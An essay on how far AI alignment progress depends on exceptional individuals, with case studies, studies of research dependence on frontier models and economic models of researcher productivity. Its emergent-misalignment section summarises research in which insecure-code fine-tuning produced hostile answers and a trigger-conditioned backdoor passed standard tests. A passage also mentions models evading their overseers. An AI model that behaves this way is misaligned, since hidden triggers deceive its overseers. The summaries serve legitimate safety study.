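Steering was possible long before 2023, though. Turner's group used GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI had released in November 2019, and researchers had been adding and subtracting word vectors since 2013. Someone who had thought of the method in early 2020 might have been two or three years ahead. An idea can therefore depend heavily on one person at first and hardly at all a few years later, when more people are studying the same models.

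Steering models with vectors is now routine. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) builds steering vectors from sparse autoencoder features to influence which language a model answers in. Shone and Dunlap found that vectors taken directly from single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

### Logical induction

Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic already knows everything that follows from them. Logical induction drops that assumption and gives sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved, such as a 10% chance that some distant digit of pi is a seven. Each probability acts as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the claim is true. The probabilities count as reasonable if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits while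 risking only a limited amount.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published "Logical Induction" in September 2016. Haim Gaifman had studied probabilities for logical sentences in 1964, and by 2005 Vladimir Vovk and others had developed forecasting methods based on a betting argument similar to the paper's. Much of the mathematics had therefore existed for about a decade, but no independent version of the final result is known.

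At a guess, Garrabrant's colleagues might have found something equivalent without him in two to five years, because they had been working on the same problem for several years and had published partial results. Without the whole group, it could easily have taken more than ten years, since no outsider had combined the ingredients in the previous ten. As with Morley's theorem, this may be because very few people were looking.

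The theorem still holds, but the procedure is far too slow to run in practice, and few people work on the subject. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related theory for decisions instead of beliefs. MIRI shifted its focus to policy and public communication in 2024.

### AI safety via debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in May 2018 that two AI systems should argue for different answers to a question while a human decides which one wins. The human may be unable to answer the question alone. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one, so that training the systems to win would make them honest.

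Suppose an adviser says that a chess move leads to a forced win. To prove it alone, the adviser would have to show a reply to every defence, far too many for anyone to check. In a debate, the opponent picks the best defence, the adviser answers it, and the judge follows only one line of play. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to make this precise. With perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, a class that covers many games of this kind. With only a written proof from a single adviser, the judge could settle only questions in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class.

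The formal idea behind the debate proposal dates from 1993, when Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor studied "debate systems", in which two opposed players try to persuade a weak verifier. They were interested in how hard certain problems are to solve approximately, and had no need to supervise a machine that knew more than they did. In 2017, programs learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing only against themselves, and Christiano, Amodei and others trained systems using human judgements. The debate proposal followed within about a year, partly from the same people.

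Two to five years is a reasonable guess for the delay. In May 2023, two groups published proposals about a week apart to have chatbots debate each other to improve their answers. Both groups could have read the 2018 paper, so their proposals are only weak evidence of independent discovery. The proposals also aimed at accuracy, not at helping a weaker judge supervise stronger systems, and the idea of using debate for supervision might have taken longer.

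Debate is still a research programme rather than a finished safety method. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% in a simple baseline. In 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute outlined how debate might support an argument that an AI system is safe, and which problems they would still have to solve.

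### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave almost none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was also strong in an open coding model but did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational.

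At first sight, this is the best candidate for a recent singleton. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate a list of possible results, and those researchers found the real ones highly surprising. The team also found the effect by accident, while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour.

But a surprising discovery can still come soon without its discoverer, because other people can have the same accident. About two weeks earlier, Laurène Vaugrante and colleagues had reported that models trained to mislead users about chosen topics also produced more toxic text, including hate speech. This is close to the same finding, though they treated it as a side effect of an attack and explored it less widely. OpenAI had let customers fine-tune GPT-4o only since August 2024, so many people had recently gained the chance to notice the effect. Without Betley's team,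 the discovery would probably have been delayed by less than a year.

Research on the topic is now active. Shone and Dunlap use it as one of their test cases. In April 2026, several members of the original team published a follow-up on "conditional misalignment". They trained models on a mix of harmless recipes and recipes containing poisonous fish. The models passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea.

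### Comparing the five ideas

| Idea | Main publications | Closest known counterpart | Guess at the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 2022–2023 | Anthropic, already working on the same problem | 3 to 12 months |
| Steering vectors | 2023 | Several groups within six months | Under 3 months |
| Logical induction | 2016 | None known | 2 to 5 years without Garrabrant, over 10 without his group |
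| Debate | 2018 | Formal version in 1993, chatbot debates in 2023 | 2 to 5 years |
| Emergent misalignment | 2025 | Similar finding two weeks earlier | Under a year |

The two ideas with the longest estimated delays are also the oldest and the most theoretical, and it is hard to tell which property explains the delays. Theory may depend more on individuals, or, as in the arrival-rate model, the delays may be longer simply because there were so few alignment researchers in 2016 and 2018.

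An idea can also depend heavily on its authors without being very useful. Logical induction probably depended most on its authors, but it has had little effect on how anyone trains or tests a language model. Researchers routinely use steering vectors, which many groups would have found. A funder would need to multiply how long an idea would have been delayed without its authors by the value of having it sooner, and the value is often harder to estimate.

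### How much the work had to wait for better models

If a result needs a particular AI model, nobody can find it before that model exists. A 2026 study tried to measure how common such results are, using 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three annual reviews of the field. A language model scored 477 of them for how much their main result depended on frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time. The other 44 contained too little evidence to score.

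| How much the main result depended on capable models | All 477 contributions | The 96 most cited |
|---|---|---|
| No model needed, or weaker models were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| A frontier model was necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Topics differed widely. All 43 papers on theory and agent foundations were in the top row of the table, as were 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. In evaluations, which test what models can and will do, stronger models helped with 62.5% of the papers. Control and monitoring had the highest share of papers that needed a frontier model, at 8.9%, which makes sense because a model too weak to evade its overseers isn't much of a test.

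The scores are rough. The author labelled ten contributions by hand and agreed with the model on only five. The other five differed by one step, and none of the disagreements involved the frontier category. The author also rescored 100 contributions with instructions that leaned towards finding dependence, and the share needing a frontier model was still only 5%. The finding that few published results needed the best models therefore seems fairly solid, but the 32.9% could be several points too high or too low. The study also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably greatest.

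For most of these contributions, then, the capability of the best models didn't determine when the work could happen. But the study compares each model with the best one of its time, so it doesn't show that researchers could have done the work years earlier. One of its examples is a 2024 paper on making models robust to unexpected failures, which used a version of Llama 2. That model was well below the frontier, but Meta had released it only in July 2023. To measure ripeness, a study would have to record how long a good enough model had been available before someone used it. That gap was about three and a half years for steering vectors and six months for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

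A good enough model is only one of the conditions an idea needs. Sparse autoencoders needed a theory of superposition, logical induction needed people who cared about the problem, and debate needed a reason to apply an old piece of mathematics to machine learning. Researchers may also lack money, data, or permission to see inside an existing model. When nobody tries an idea for years after a capable model becomes available, an unusual person might have produced it much sooner, but so might a larger field. The study can't separate these possibilities because its scores measure dependence on models, not on people.

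However, the share of work that needed no model or only a weaker one fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, and then stayed roughly level. The author suggests that capable chatbots gave researchers new material to work with. A change like that lets many people start on many new questions at once, so one would expect several groups to find the same thing.

Highly cited work depended more on model capability than other work did, and there are at least two possible explanations. Better models may lead to more important results, or researchers may prefer to cite work on the models they currently use. The percentage for highly cited work is also uncertain, because only seven of the 96 most cited papers needed a frontier model. Papers with an author at a frontier company made up 36.3% of those with a known affiliation but 52.0% of the most cited. Where influential work does need a company's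 best model, access to that model may be harder to replace than any one researcher.

### Predicting the experiments in a paper

Another 2026 study gives a rough test of how far one finding determines the work that follows it. The study kept the headline finding of each of four recent alignment papers, removed the follow-up experiments, and asked seven language models to propose what was missing, with four attempts each and up to 64 proposals per attempt. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether any proposal matched a hidden experiment.

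| Paper | Hidden experiments | Best single model, on average | All models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Each model works without knowing what the others have proposed, whereas rival scientists may hear of a discovery and stop. For the paper on model specifications, which describe how a model should behave, the models between them proposed every follow-up experiment. Once somebody had the main result, other researchers could probably have come up with those experiments.

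The models failed on one paper, the April 2026 follow-up to emergent misalignment. They proposed changing the mix of harmful and harmless data and testing whether further safety training would remove the problem. The five experiments they missed all involved inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell a model to misbehave during training to make it less likely to misbehave afterwards. The paper shows that this protection can fail when a prompt resembles the training data. Even when given one of these five findings, three of the models recovered at most two of the other four in 35 attempts.

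The study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether this connection needed an exceptional researcher. Other specialists given the same shortened paper might have missed it too. Two teams published papers on inoculation prompting on the same day in October 2025, so that idea wasn't unique to one person. The models also proposed sensible experiments that the paper didn't include, such as asking someone to find the hidden trigger without seeing the training data. The study counted these as failures, although a different team might reasonably have run them.

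Four papers are also far too few to show how predictable alignment research is in general. Claude Opus 4.8 chose which claims to hide, judged the proposals and was one of the seven models that wrote them, so its judgment of what counts as the same experiment affects every number. The pooled results are also generous, because seven models making 64 proposals four times each could produce 1,792 proposals for one paper, and a researcher would still have to decide which to run.

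Models seem weaker at choosing, which is a large part of research taste, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time on the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people.

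Whether the models had already seen the papers is also disputed. The study first reported that two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, had memorised the Alignment Pretraining paper, and excluded them from its pooled score. A critic pointed out that Haiku had come out two months before the paper. One of the study's authors admitted giving wrong dates, then tested whether models could name each paper's authors from its title. None could name any for Alignment Pretraining. Some named four of the five for Conditional Misalignment, probably because they knew the team's earlier work. The critic doubted that any of the papers had been memorised, and worried more about small samples and whether the prompts had brought out the models' best work. Memorisation would raise scores, so it might help explain the 8 out of 8 but not the 2 out of 7.

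The study's largest limitation on the question of rare individuals is that it supplies the headline finding. The hard part of discovering emergent misalignment was noticing that training a model on bad code had changed how it answered questions about everything else. Once Betley's team had reported that, hundreds of people could think of controls. A more direct test would take a model whose training data ended before February 2025, give it the research published up to then, and see whether it ever proposed the original experiment.

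## Whether adding researchers speeds up the work

The claim that adding researchers doesn't speed progress needs its own evidence. Nate Soares made the best-known argument for it in alignment. Economists have tried for decades to measure the same effect in other kinds of research.

### Why alignment researchers may not stack

Soares says researchers "stack" if four times as many of them can finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He argued in 2023 that people able to lead alignment research mostly don't stack, because each pursues a new direction. He saw no synergy between the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the debate approach. In his view, John Wentworth's arrival in the field didn't speed up either programme.

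Soares's explanation is that the range of possible approaches is huge, few people have an intuition strong enough to guide them through it, and those who do rarely share the same one. Helpers can perhaps double a leader's speed, but a second leader won't join the first. Soares had tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, and all had failed. He thought it was normal for leaders in a new field to go in different directions, but worrying if the field has little time.

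Suppose that every leader's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years. Ten leaders would then need 30 years, the same as one. This is Soares's own toy model, and he calls it crude. A slightly more realistic version lets the paths differ in length, with every length between 10 and 50 years equally likely. If n leaders each follow a separate path, the expected length of the shortest is:

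10 + 40 / (n + 1)

The formula works because n random points divide the 40-year range into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average, and the shortest path ends one gap above the minimum.

| Research leaders | Expected wait on separate paths | Expected wait if they stacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 18 years | 7.5 years |
| 9 | 14 years | 3.3 years |
| 39 | 11 years | 0.8 years |

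The first three extra leaders save 12 years, but the next five save only four more. Adding leaders alone can't bring the expected wait below ten years. But if helpers can double a leader's speed, giving helpers to all four leaders would cut the wait from 18 years to nine, a bigger saving than any number of new leaders could offer. So even if leaders' efforts don't add together, a field that already has a few leaders may have good reason to hire helpers.

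The pessimism in this example comes mostly from the ten-year minimum. One reader of Soares's argument suggested an exponential distribution, in which a researcher has the same chance of succeeding each year, however long they have already worked. If the average is 30 years, the expected wait for the first of n researchers to succeed is 30/n years, the same as if their work had stacked. Four people who never speak to each other would do as well as a perfectly coordinated team of four. As in the arrival-rate model, the weakness of this assumption is that it allows someone to solve the whole problem in the first week, so the disagreement is over how likely such a quick solution is.

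Other readers thought that most research directions fail, and that nobody can tell which will work until someone tries them. If each direction has an independent 10% chance of working, ten directions give a 65% chance that at least one does, and 30 give 96%. On this view, more researchers make finding a solution more likely, even if they don't find it sooner. But directions that share a mistaken premise aren't independent, so 30 research groups with the same background may provide far fewer than 30 separate chances.

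Several respondents agreed that leaders can't speed up a single approach by combining their efforts, but didn't see this as a problem yet. They argued that a field that doesn't know where the answer lies should explore widely before concentrating on the best approaches. Even a failed approach, they said, helps the next person, who can read about it instead of spending years on it.

Another reader replied that full stacking is an unreasonable standard because hardly any complex project meets it. A thousand people can build a nuclear power station, but nobody expects a million to build it a thousand times faster. The reader also pointed out that coordinating a team is a separate skill, so Soares's attempts might have failed more because of management than because of the nature of alignment work.

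Some of the problem may also be cultural. One researcher complained that people in the field enjoy inventing their own formal systems more than reading the literature, and that online forums reward them for it. Academic journals, by contrast, usually reject papers that ignore earlier work. The researcher thought the field could have understood agency several years sooner by building on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Another reader wondered what the leading alignment researchers would put in an elementary textbook if they wrote one together. If much of what each leader knows is unwritten, newcomers can build on it only by working closely with that leader. These obstacles would make each new researcher add less, even on work that is easy to divide, but money and good editors could remove some of the obstacles.

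Researchers in some parts of alignment do build on each other's work. The groups that developed sparse autoencoders could do this because they shared a theory and a technique, which Yudkowsky and Christiano did not. Soares's argument fits the founders of rival programmes much better than the people working within one.

### Serial and parallel work

In an earlier argument, from 2022, Soares distinguished serial work, which must be done step by step, from parallel work, which can be divided among people working at the same time. He imagined that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People could do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

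Soares gives an example in which alignment requires 900 researcher-years of work that can be done in parallel, plus four pieces that each take one person 25 years. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Four hundred people would also need 25 years, because the long pieces can't be divided. If dangerous AI were 26 years away, research that brought it two years closer would be disastrous even if it completed all the parallel work, because only 24 years would remain for the long pieces. Soares uses the example to argue against people who justify making AI more capable on the grounds that it also helps alignment.

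He placed research that is close to observing existing systems at the parallel end, since many people can make observations at once. Research that needs new concepts is closer to the serial end. In the worst case, a new generation has to grow up with a half-right theory before anyone can see what is wrong with it. But someone who helped establish a theory can also challenge it, as Cammarata did.

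The numbers in the example are invented, and Soares says that his real view is more complicated. Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment research is serial. The example also separates theory from observation too neatly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on theory, but one of its researchers describes a central part of its programme as "extremely parallelizable". The aim is to estimate how a neural network will behave on average by analysing its internal numbers, without running it on many examples. Each type of network needs its own method of estimation, so ARC can give different types to academics who already understand them.

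Other parts of the same programme don't divide up like this. ARC also wants to estimate behaviour on the messy inputs that real users type, and it has turned that into a series of well-defined technical questions. These questions require too much background for an outsider to take one on, though the researcher thinks ARC could fix this with some work. The work on how to describe the structure that training creates inside a network is even less developed, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

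According to the same researcher, the many concrete problems followed from one new principle that ARC adopted about a year earlier. A small group may therefore have to succeed at the serial work before a large number of people can be useful. Hiring those people before then would waste much of their time, but waiting too long afterward would leave the principle largely unused.

### The research production function

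Economists describe the effect of extra researchers with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI research. In one common notation, it is:

progress = δ × L^λ × A^φ

- Progress is the amount of new knowledge per year.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive researchers are.
- L is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is how well they add up. A value below 1 means that they get in each other's way, for example by duplicating work.
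- A is the stock of existing knowledge.
- φ (phi) is how that stock affects the next discovery. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, the easy discoveries have gone and the remaining ones are harder.

Doubling the number of researchers, L, multiplies progress per year by 2^λ. Progress doubles if λ is 1 (perfect stacking), rises by 68% if λ is 0.75, and rises by 41% if λ is 0.5.

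| λ | Gain from doubling researchers | Time for four times as many to do a 12-month job | Increase in researchers needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 months | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 68% | 4.2 months | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 41% | 6 months | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 15% | 9.1 months | 32 times |

These figures don't depend on φ, because a large team and a small one face the same difficulties on the way to the same result. φ determines how hard the next job will be. In the example with paths of 10 to 50 years, four leaders are 1.67 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.37. For 39 leaders, λ is only 0.27. A single value of λ may therefore describe small changes in a field's size quite well but large changes badly.

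If λ is 0.5, the recent doubling in McAleese's count of technical researchers made the field about 41% faster, assuming the newcomers were as able and well equipped as the existing researchers.

Economists don't agree on λ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found "no consensus" in the literature. They used a value of 1 for their main results and checked them with 0.75. They also cite an economist who considered values above 1, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. A meta-analysis of published estimates found an average of only about 0.2, along with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that counted workers.

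Some of the disagreement is probably about timing. As Bloom and colleagues point out, doubling the number of researchers in a single year would cause a lot of duplication and force employers to hire less able people. The same increase would cause less trouble if it were spread over many years. The alignment field has been growing fast, which is a reason to expect a λ towards the lower end for now. Most of the published estimates also concern whole countries or industries, so it would be a mistake to use any of them as a measurement of alignment research.

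### Whether ideas get harder to find

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. With the most cautious count of spending, the increase is still eightfold.

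"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in almost every case it examines. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while the productivity growth that each researcher generates has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the companies in the paper's sample.

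Economists often report β, which is 1 − φ, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the whole economy, which makes φ about −2.4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a slightly lower β of 3.1, again assuming that λ is 1. But for computer chips, β is only 0.2, so φ is 0.8. Chip research needed so many more people because the industry was growing so fast, even though its ideas were getting harder to find more slowly than in most other areas.

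A positive φ seems to conflict with the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Bloom and colleagues treat steady exponential growth as the natural state. After 25 doublings of chip density, the next doubling adds over 30 million times as many transistors to a chip as the first did, and it would be strange if that took no extra effort. Chip research has become enormously more productive in transistors added per researcher, but much less productive in percentage growth per researcher.

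The choice of units matters just as much in other estimates of φ. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, reviewed published estimates and concluded that φ was high but below 1, far from −2.4. Studies in this literature measure knowledge in different ways, including with patents, and a field can keep producing patents while productivity barely rises. Nobody has a good measure of A for alignment. The number of papers would be a poor one, since it rose more than fifteenfold in three years and hardly anyone thinks the problem is fifteen times closer to a solution.

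Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in two categories of cancer research rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. They suggest that in some areas new ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later. This pattern may be more relevant to a young field like alignment than their other results. If alignment is still in the early phase, today's researchers may be making each other more productive through shared tools and clearer problems, even if some are duplicating work.

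Productivity per researcher can also fall because the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce employed in research tripled. They inferred ability from earnings. People who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin were less able than the average researcher. Most of the fall came from the expansion of college education.

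The estimate assumes that earnings reflect ability, but a brilliant researcher in an unfashionable subject may earn very little. If the result is roughly right, part of the apparent fall in research productivity comes from newcomers being less able on average, and that part will stop when research stops taking a growing share of workers. A workforce that tripled while its average ability halved would still do one and a half times as much as before. The best researchers could also still do as much as they did before, as long as newcomers didn't take up their time or funding.

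As alignment research grows, the average quality of its researchers could fall or rise. If the field attracted the most motivated and able people first, later recruits will lower the average. But if it started with whoever happened to know about the problem, growth may bring in experienced machine-learning researchers who are better at the work than some of the pioneers. The headcounts don't show which of these happened.

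### Estimates for AI research

The closest estimates to alignment come from research on making AI more efficient. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report work by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of the "returns to research effort", or r, range from 1.2 to 1.9. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the usual definition, r = λ/β, which is the same as:

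r = λ / (1 − φ)

If r is above 1, AI systems that do research on themselves could improve faster and faster, because each improvement would bring the next one sooner. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described the evidence on this as inconclusive in 2025, even in the most detailed study then available. Chan and colleagues stress that the newer estimates are very uncertain.

The value of r alone doesn't show how much adding researchers would speed up progress. If r is 1.5, doubling the number of researchers could speed up progress by 68% (if λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5) or by only 23% (if λ is 0.3 and φ is 0.8). To distinguish between these cases, economists would need data on how progress responded when the number of researchers changed but the stock of knowledge didn't.

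How much new researchers help also depends on computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replaces L with a measure of research effort that combines labor and computing power. In the most extreme case, every experiment needs a fixed amount of each. Ten researchers with enough chips for ten experiments would gain nothing from ten new colleagues unless they also got more chips. If people can substitute for chips, such as by designing experiments that need fewer of them, the new colleagues would help even without more chips. An alignment team that waits weeks for access to a large model is closer to the first case, and a group proving theorems is closer to the second.

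The shape of the equation is an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version in which progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. In that version, going from 100 researchers to 200 speeds up progress by 15%, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 speeds it up by only 10%. With a fixed λ, both doublings would have the same proportional effect. Starting from McAleese's figure of 600 people, another doubling would speed up progress by about 11% in the logarithmic version.

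### Large fields and large teams

Extra researchers might also slow a field down by making new ideas harder to notice. Johan Chu and James Evans tested this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), which covers 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when researchers published more papers in a subject, citations went more heavily to papers that were already famous, and the list of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year.

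In electrical and electronic engineering, for example, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that people can't keep up with so many papers and fall back on the ones everybody knows, so even a good new idea struggles to get the sustained attention it needs to catch on.

This is good evidence that attention becomes more concentrated as fields grow, but much weaker evidence that progress slows. A famous paper may remain among the most cited because everyone uses its method or software, which they can do while making rapid progress. If scientists copy many of their references from other papers, as Simkin estimated, a larger literature would also give citations to famous papers more chances to be copied. Large fields are also often older, and researchers in an older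 field may have good reasons to agree on its core ideas.

Alignment is a small field by these standards, with fewer than 10,000 articles a year even on ETO's broad count. But most alignment researchers also compete for attention within machine learning, a far larger field where a new idea about alignment could easily go unnoticed. Ten years ago, when alignment had a few dozen researchers, the same idea would have reached nearly all of them.

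Evans had earlier studied team size with Lingfei Wu and Dashun Wang. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019) covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Wu and colleagues scored them with the disruption index. Small teams scored higher, meaning their work more often displaced what it built on. As teams grew from one person to 50, their papers fell about 70 percentiles in the disruption ranking. Most of the difference remained between small and large teams that included the same person, so it isn't just that unusual people prefer to work alone.

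However, a small change in score can produce a large drop in percentile, because so many papers score close to zero. A deeper problem is that longer reference lists push the index towards zero, as Alexander Petersen and colleagues (2024) showed. Reference lists and teams have both grown over the decades, so some of the apparent effect of team size could come from longer reference lists. Large teams also tend to have more earlier papers of their own to cite, and one extra citation can change a score completely, as it did for Higgs.

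Even if small teams are more disruptive, that doesn't justify keeping the field small, since 600 researchers can form 200 teams of three or 12 teams of 50. The result would favour funding more small groups, but large groups would still be needed to develop the ideas that small teams start. Logical induction came from a group of five and debate from a group of three, which fits the pattern, but two well-known examples are very weak evidence.

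### Whether growth drew the field to easy problems

John Wentworth criticized the field's growth more seriously in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He had hoped that alignment would settle on shared methods and start to move faster. Instead, he thinks most researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

His main explanation could hold even if everyone were hardworking and honest. Two new graduates might each spend a few months on alignment. One looks for a way to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when it could tamper with the evidence people use to check it. She learns why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy. The other works on debate and gets modest results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. After many such cases, the field consists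 mostly of people with visible results, whether or not those results matter.

Wentworth adds that newcomers tend to flinch from the hardest problems within seconds of seeing them, and then find reasons to work on something else. Companies have a similar bias, because a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer a theory of safety that permits it. Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. Many newcomers came through student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He considers most of them fairly typical science and engineering students who lack the technical background to make progress on the core problems.

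His description of where people work has some support. *PSA*, a short post by two AI safety researchers, argues that almost nobody is directly trying to align superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. They could name only a few groups, including ARC and parts of Google DeepMind. They write that most of the field does less direct work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, but they avoid calling this a mistake.

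Wentworth's argument, however, assumes that most current research misses the important problems. He says he won't try to prove this and refers readers to other posts. He also concedes that, under his model of selection, the easy problems could be the right ones. The model explains why a field would fill up with tractable work but gives no reason to think that work is useless.

One reply to *PSA* defends such work. The writer estimates that a few hundred people do research that deserves to be called alignment, including work on supervising capable models and on how training generalises. Many of them don't expect their methods to work at every level of capability, but hope to align systems slightly more capable than people, which would then help with the next generation. The writer agrees that the field underrates methods that would scale indefinitely, and thinks the gradual approach has a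 real chance of failing. But the writer calls it a "huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help.

In the same discussion, one participant claimed that nearly every branch of science since the eighteenth century had grown out of trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, and gave early nuclear reactors as an example. Another pointed to general relativity, which Einstein developed largely from theoretical principles. A third replied that the first reactor builders already knew that a chain reaction would grow exponentially past a certain threshold. They still had to measure a great deal, but they could use theory to decide what to measure and to identify dangerous conditions.

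That last point favours having some people work on the hard conceptual questions, even if most run experiments. If the concepts behind an experiment are poor, it can go wrong without anyone noticing, as happened with the misleading quality scores for sparse autoencoders. Learning by trial and error is also limited if the first serious failure of a superintelligent system could leave no chance to correct it. However, researchers found the problem with the autoencoder scores by running another experiment.

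Wentworth's account also leaves it unclear how much harm growth has done. Suppose a field of 50 people has 10 working on the core problems, and it grows to 600 people with 30 working on them. Their share has fallen from 20% to 5%, but three times as many people are doing the work that Wentworth values. Growth would have set that work back only if the other 570 took its funding or drew away people who would otherwise have done it. This could well have happened, because newcomers copy what they see around them, and Chu and Evans found that attention tends to settle on what is already popular. But nobody has counted how many people worked on the core problems each year, so the claim that growth set the work back still rests on a plausible argument about incentives.

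As a remedy, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past the PhD, and giving them a community largely separate from the existing field. He doesn't insist on a PhD, since he has only an undergraduate degree. He has tried training people who lacked this background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard problems tend to see a way to approach them immediately. He gives no figures for how many physicists have tried or what they achieved afterwards.

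## Whether exceptional researchers can be picked out in advance

Wentworth's plan to recruit people with the ability of an experienced physicist works only if recruiters can recognise them. The same is true of any plan to concentrate places and money on a talented few. The worse selectors are at judging ability, the more of the best candidates such a plan would miss.

### How much a wider search gains

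A common model of a heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a candidate's ability exceeds x is:

P(ability > x) = 1 / x^α

The weakest candidate has an ability of 1, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, one candidate in 100 is at least ten times as able as the weakest, and one in 10,000 is at least 100 times as able. The best of n candidates will have an ability somewhere near √n, the level that one candidate in n exceeds. The expected ability of the best candidate is about 1.77 times that, or 17.7 for 100 candidates and 35.4 for 400, so it doubles when there are four times as many candidates.

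The gain from considering more candidates depends heavily on the tail of the distribution of ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 400 about 3.0, which hardly justifies the larger search. The Q factors of Sinatra's physicists are more spread out than a bell curve but less than a Pareto distribution, and quadrupling the candidates would raise the best Q by about a quarter. Lotka's law with an exponent of 2.5 corresponds to a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5, which would make the best of 400 people 2.5 times as productive as the best of 100. But Lotka counted papers, and small differences in ability can produce large differences in output, as Shockley's hurdles show, so ability may vary less than Lotka's law suggests.

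### What a weak test can find

If a programme has ten places and can't tell which applicants are best, it gains nothing from having 400 applicants instead of 100, because ten random picks will be just as good on average. To benefit from a wide search, it needs a good test or more places.

Suppose test scores and the logarithm of ability both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r. People in the top 1% on the test score 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on average, but their log ability averages only r times that, or 0.8 standard deviations if r is 0.3. If ability varies as much as the physicists' Q, the test would select people about 1.4 times as able as the typical applicant, while a perfect test would select people 3.4 times as able.

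| Correlation between test and log ability | Average gain from taking the top 1% | Share of the true top 1% found by taking the top 1% | Share found by taking the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 standard deviations | 6% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 13% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 38% | 98% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 100% | 100% |

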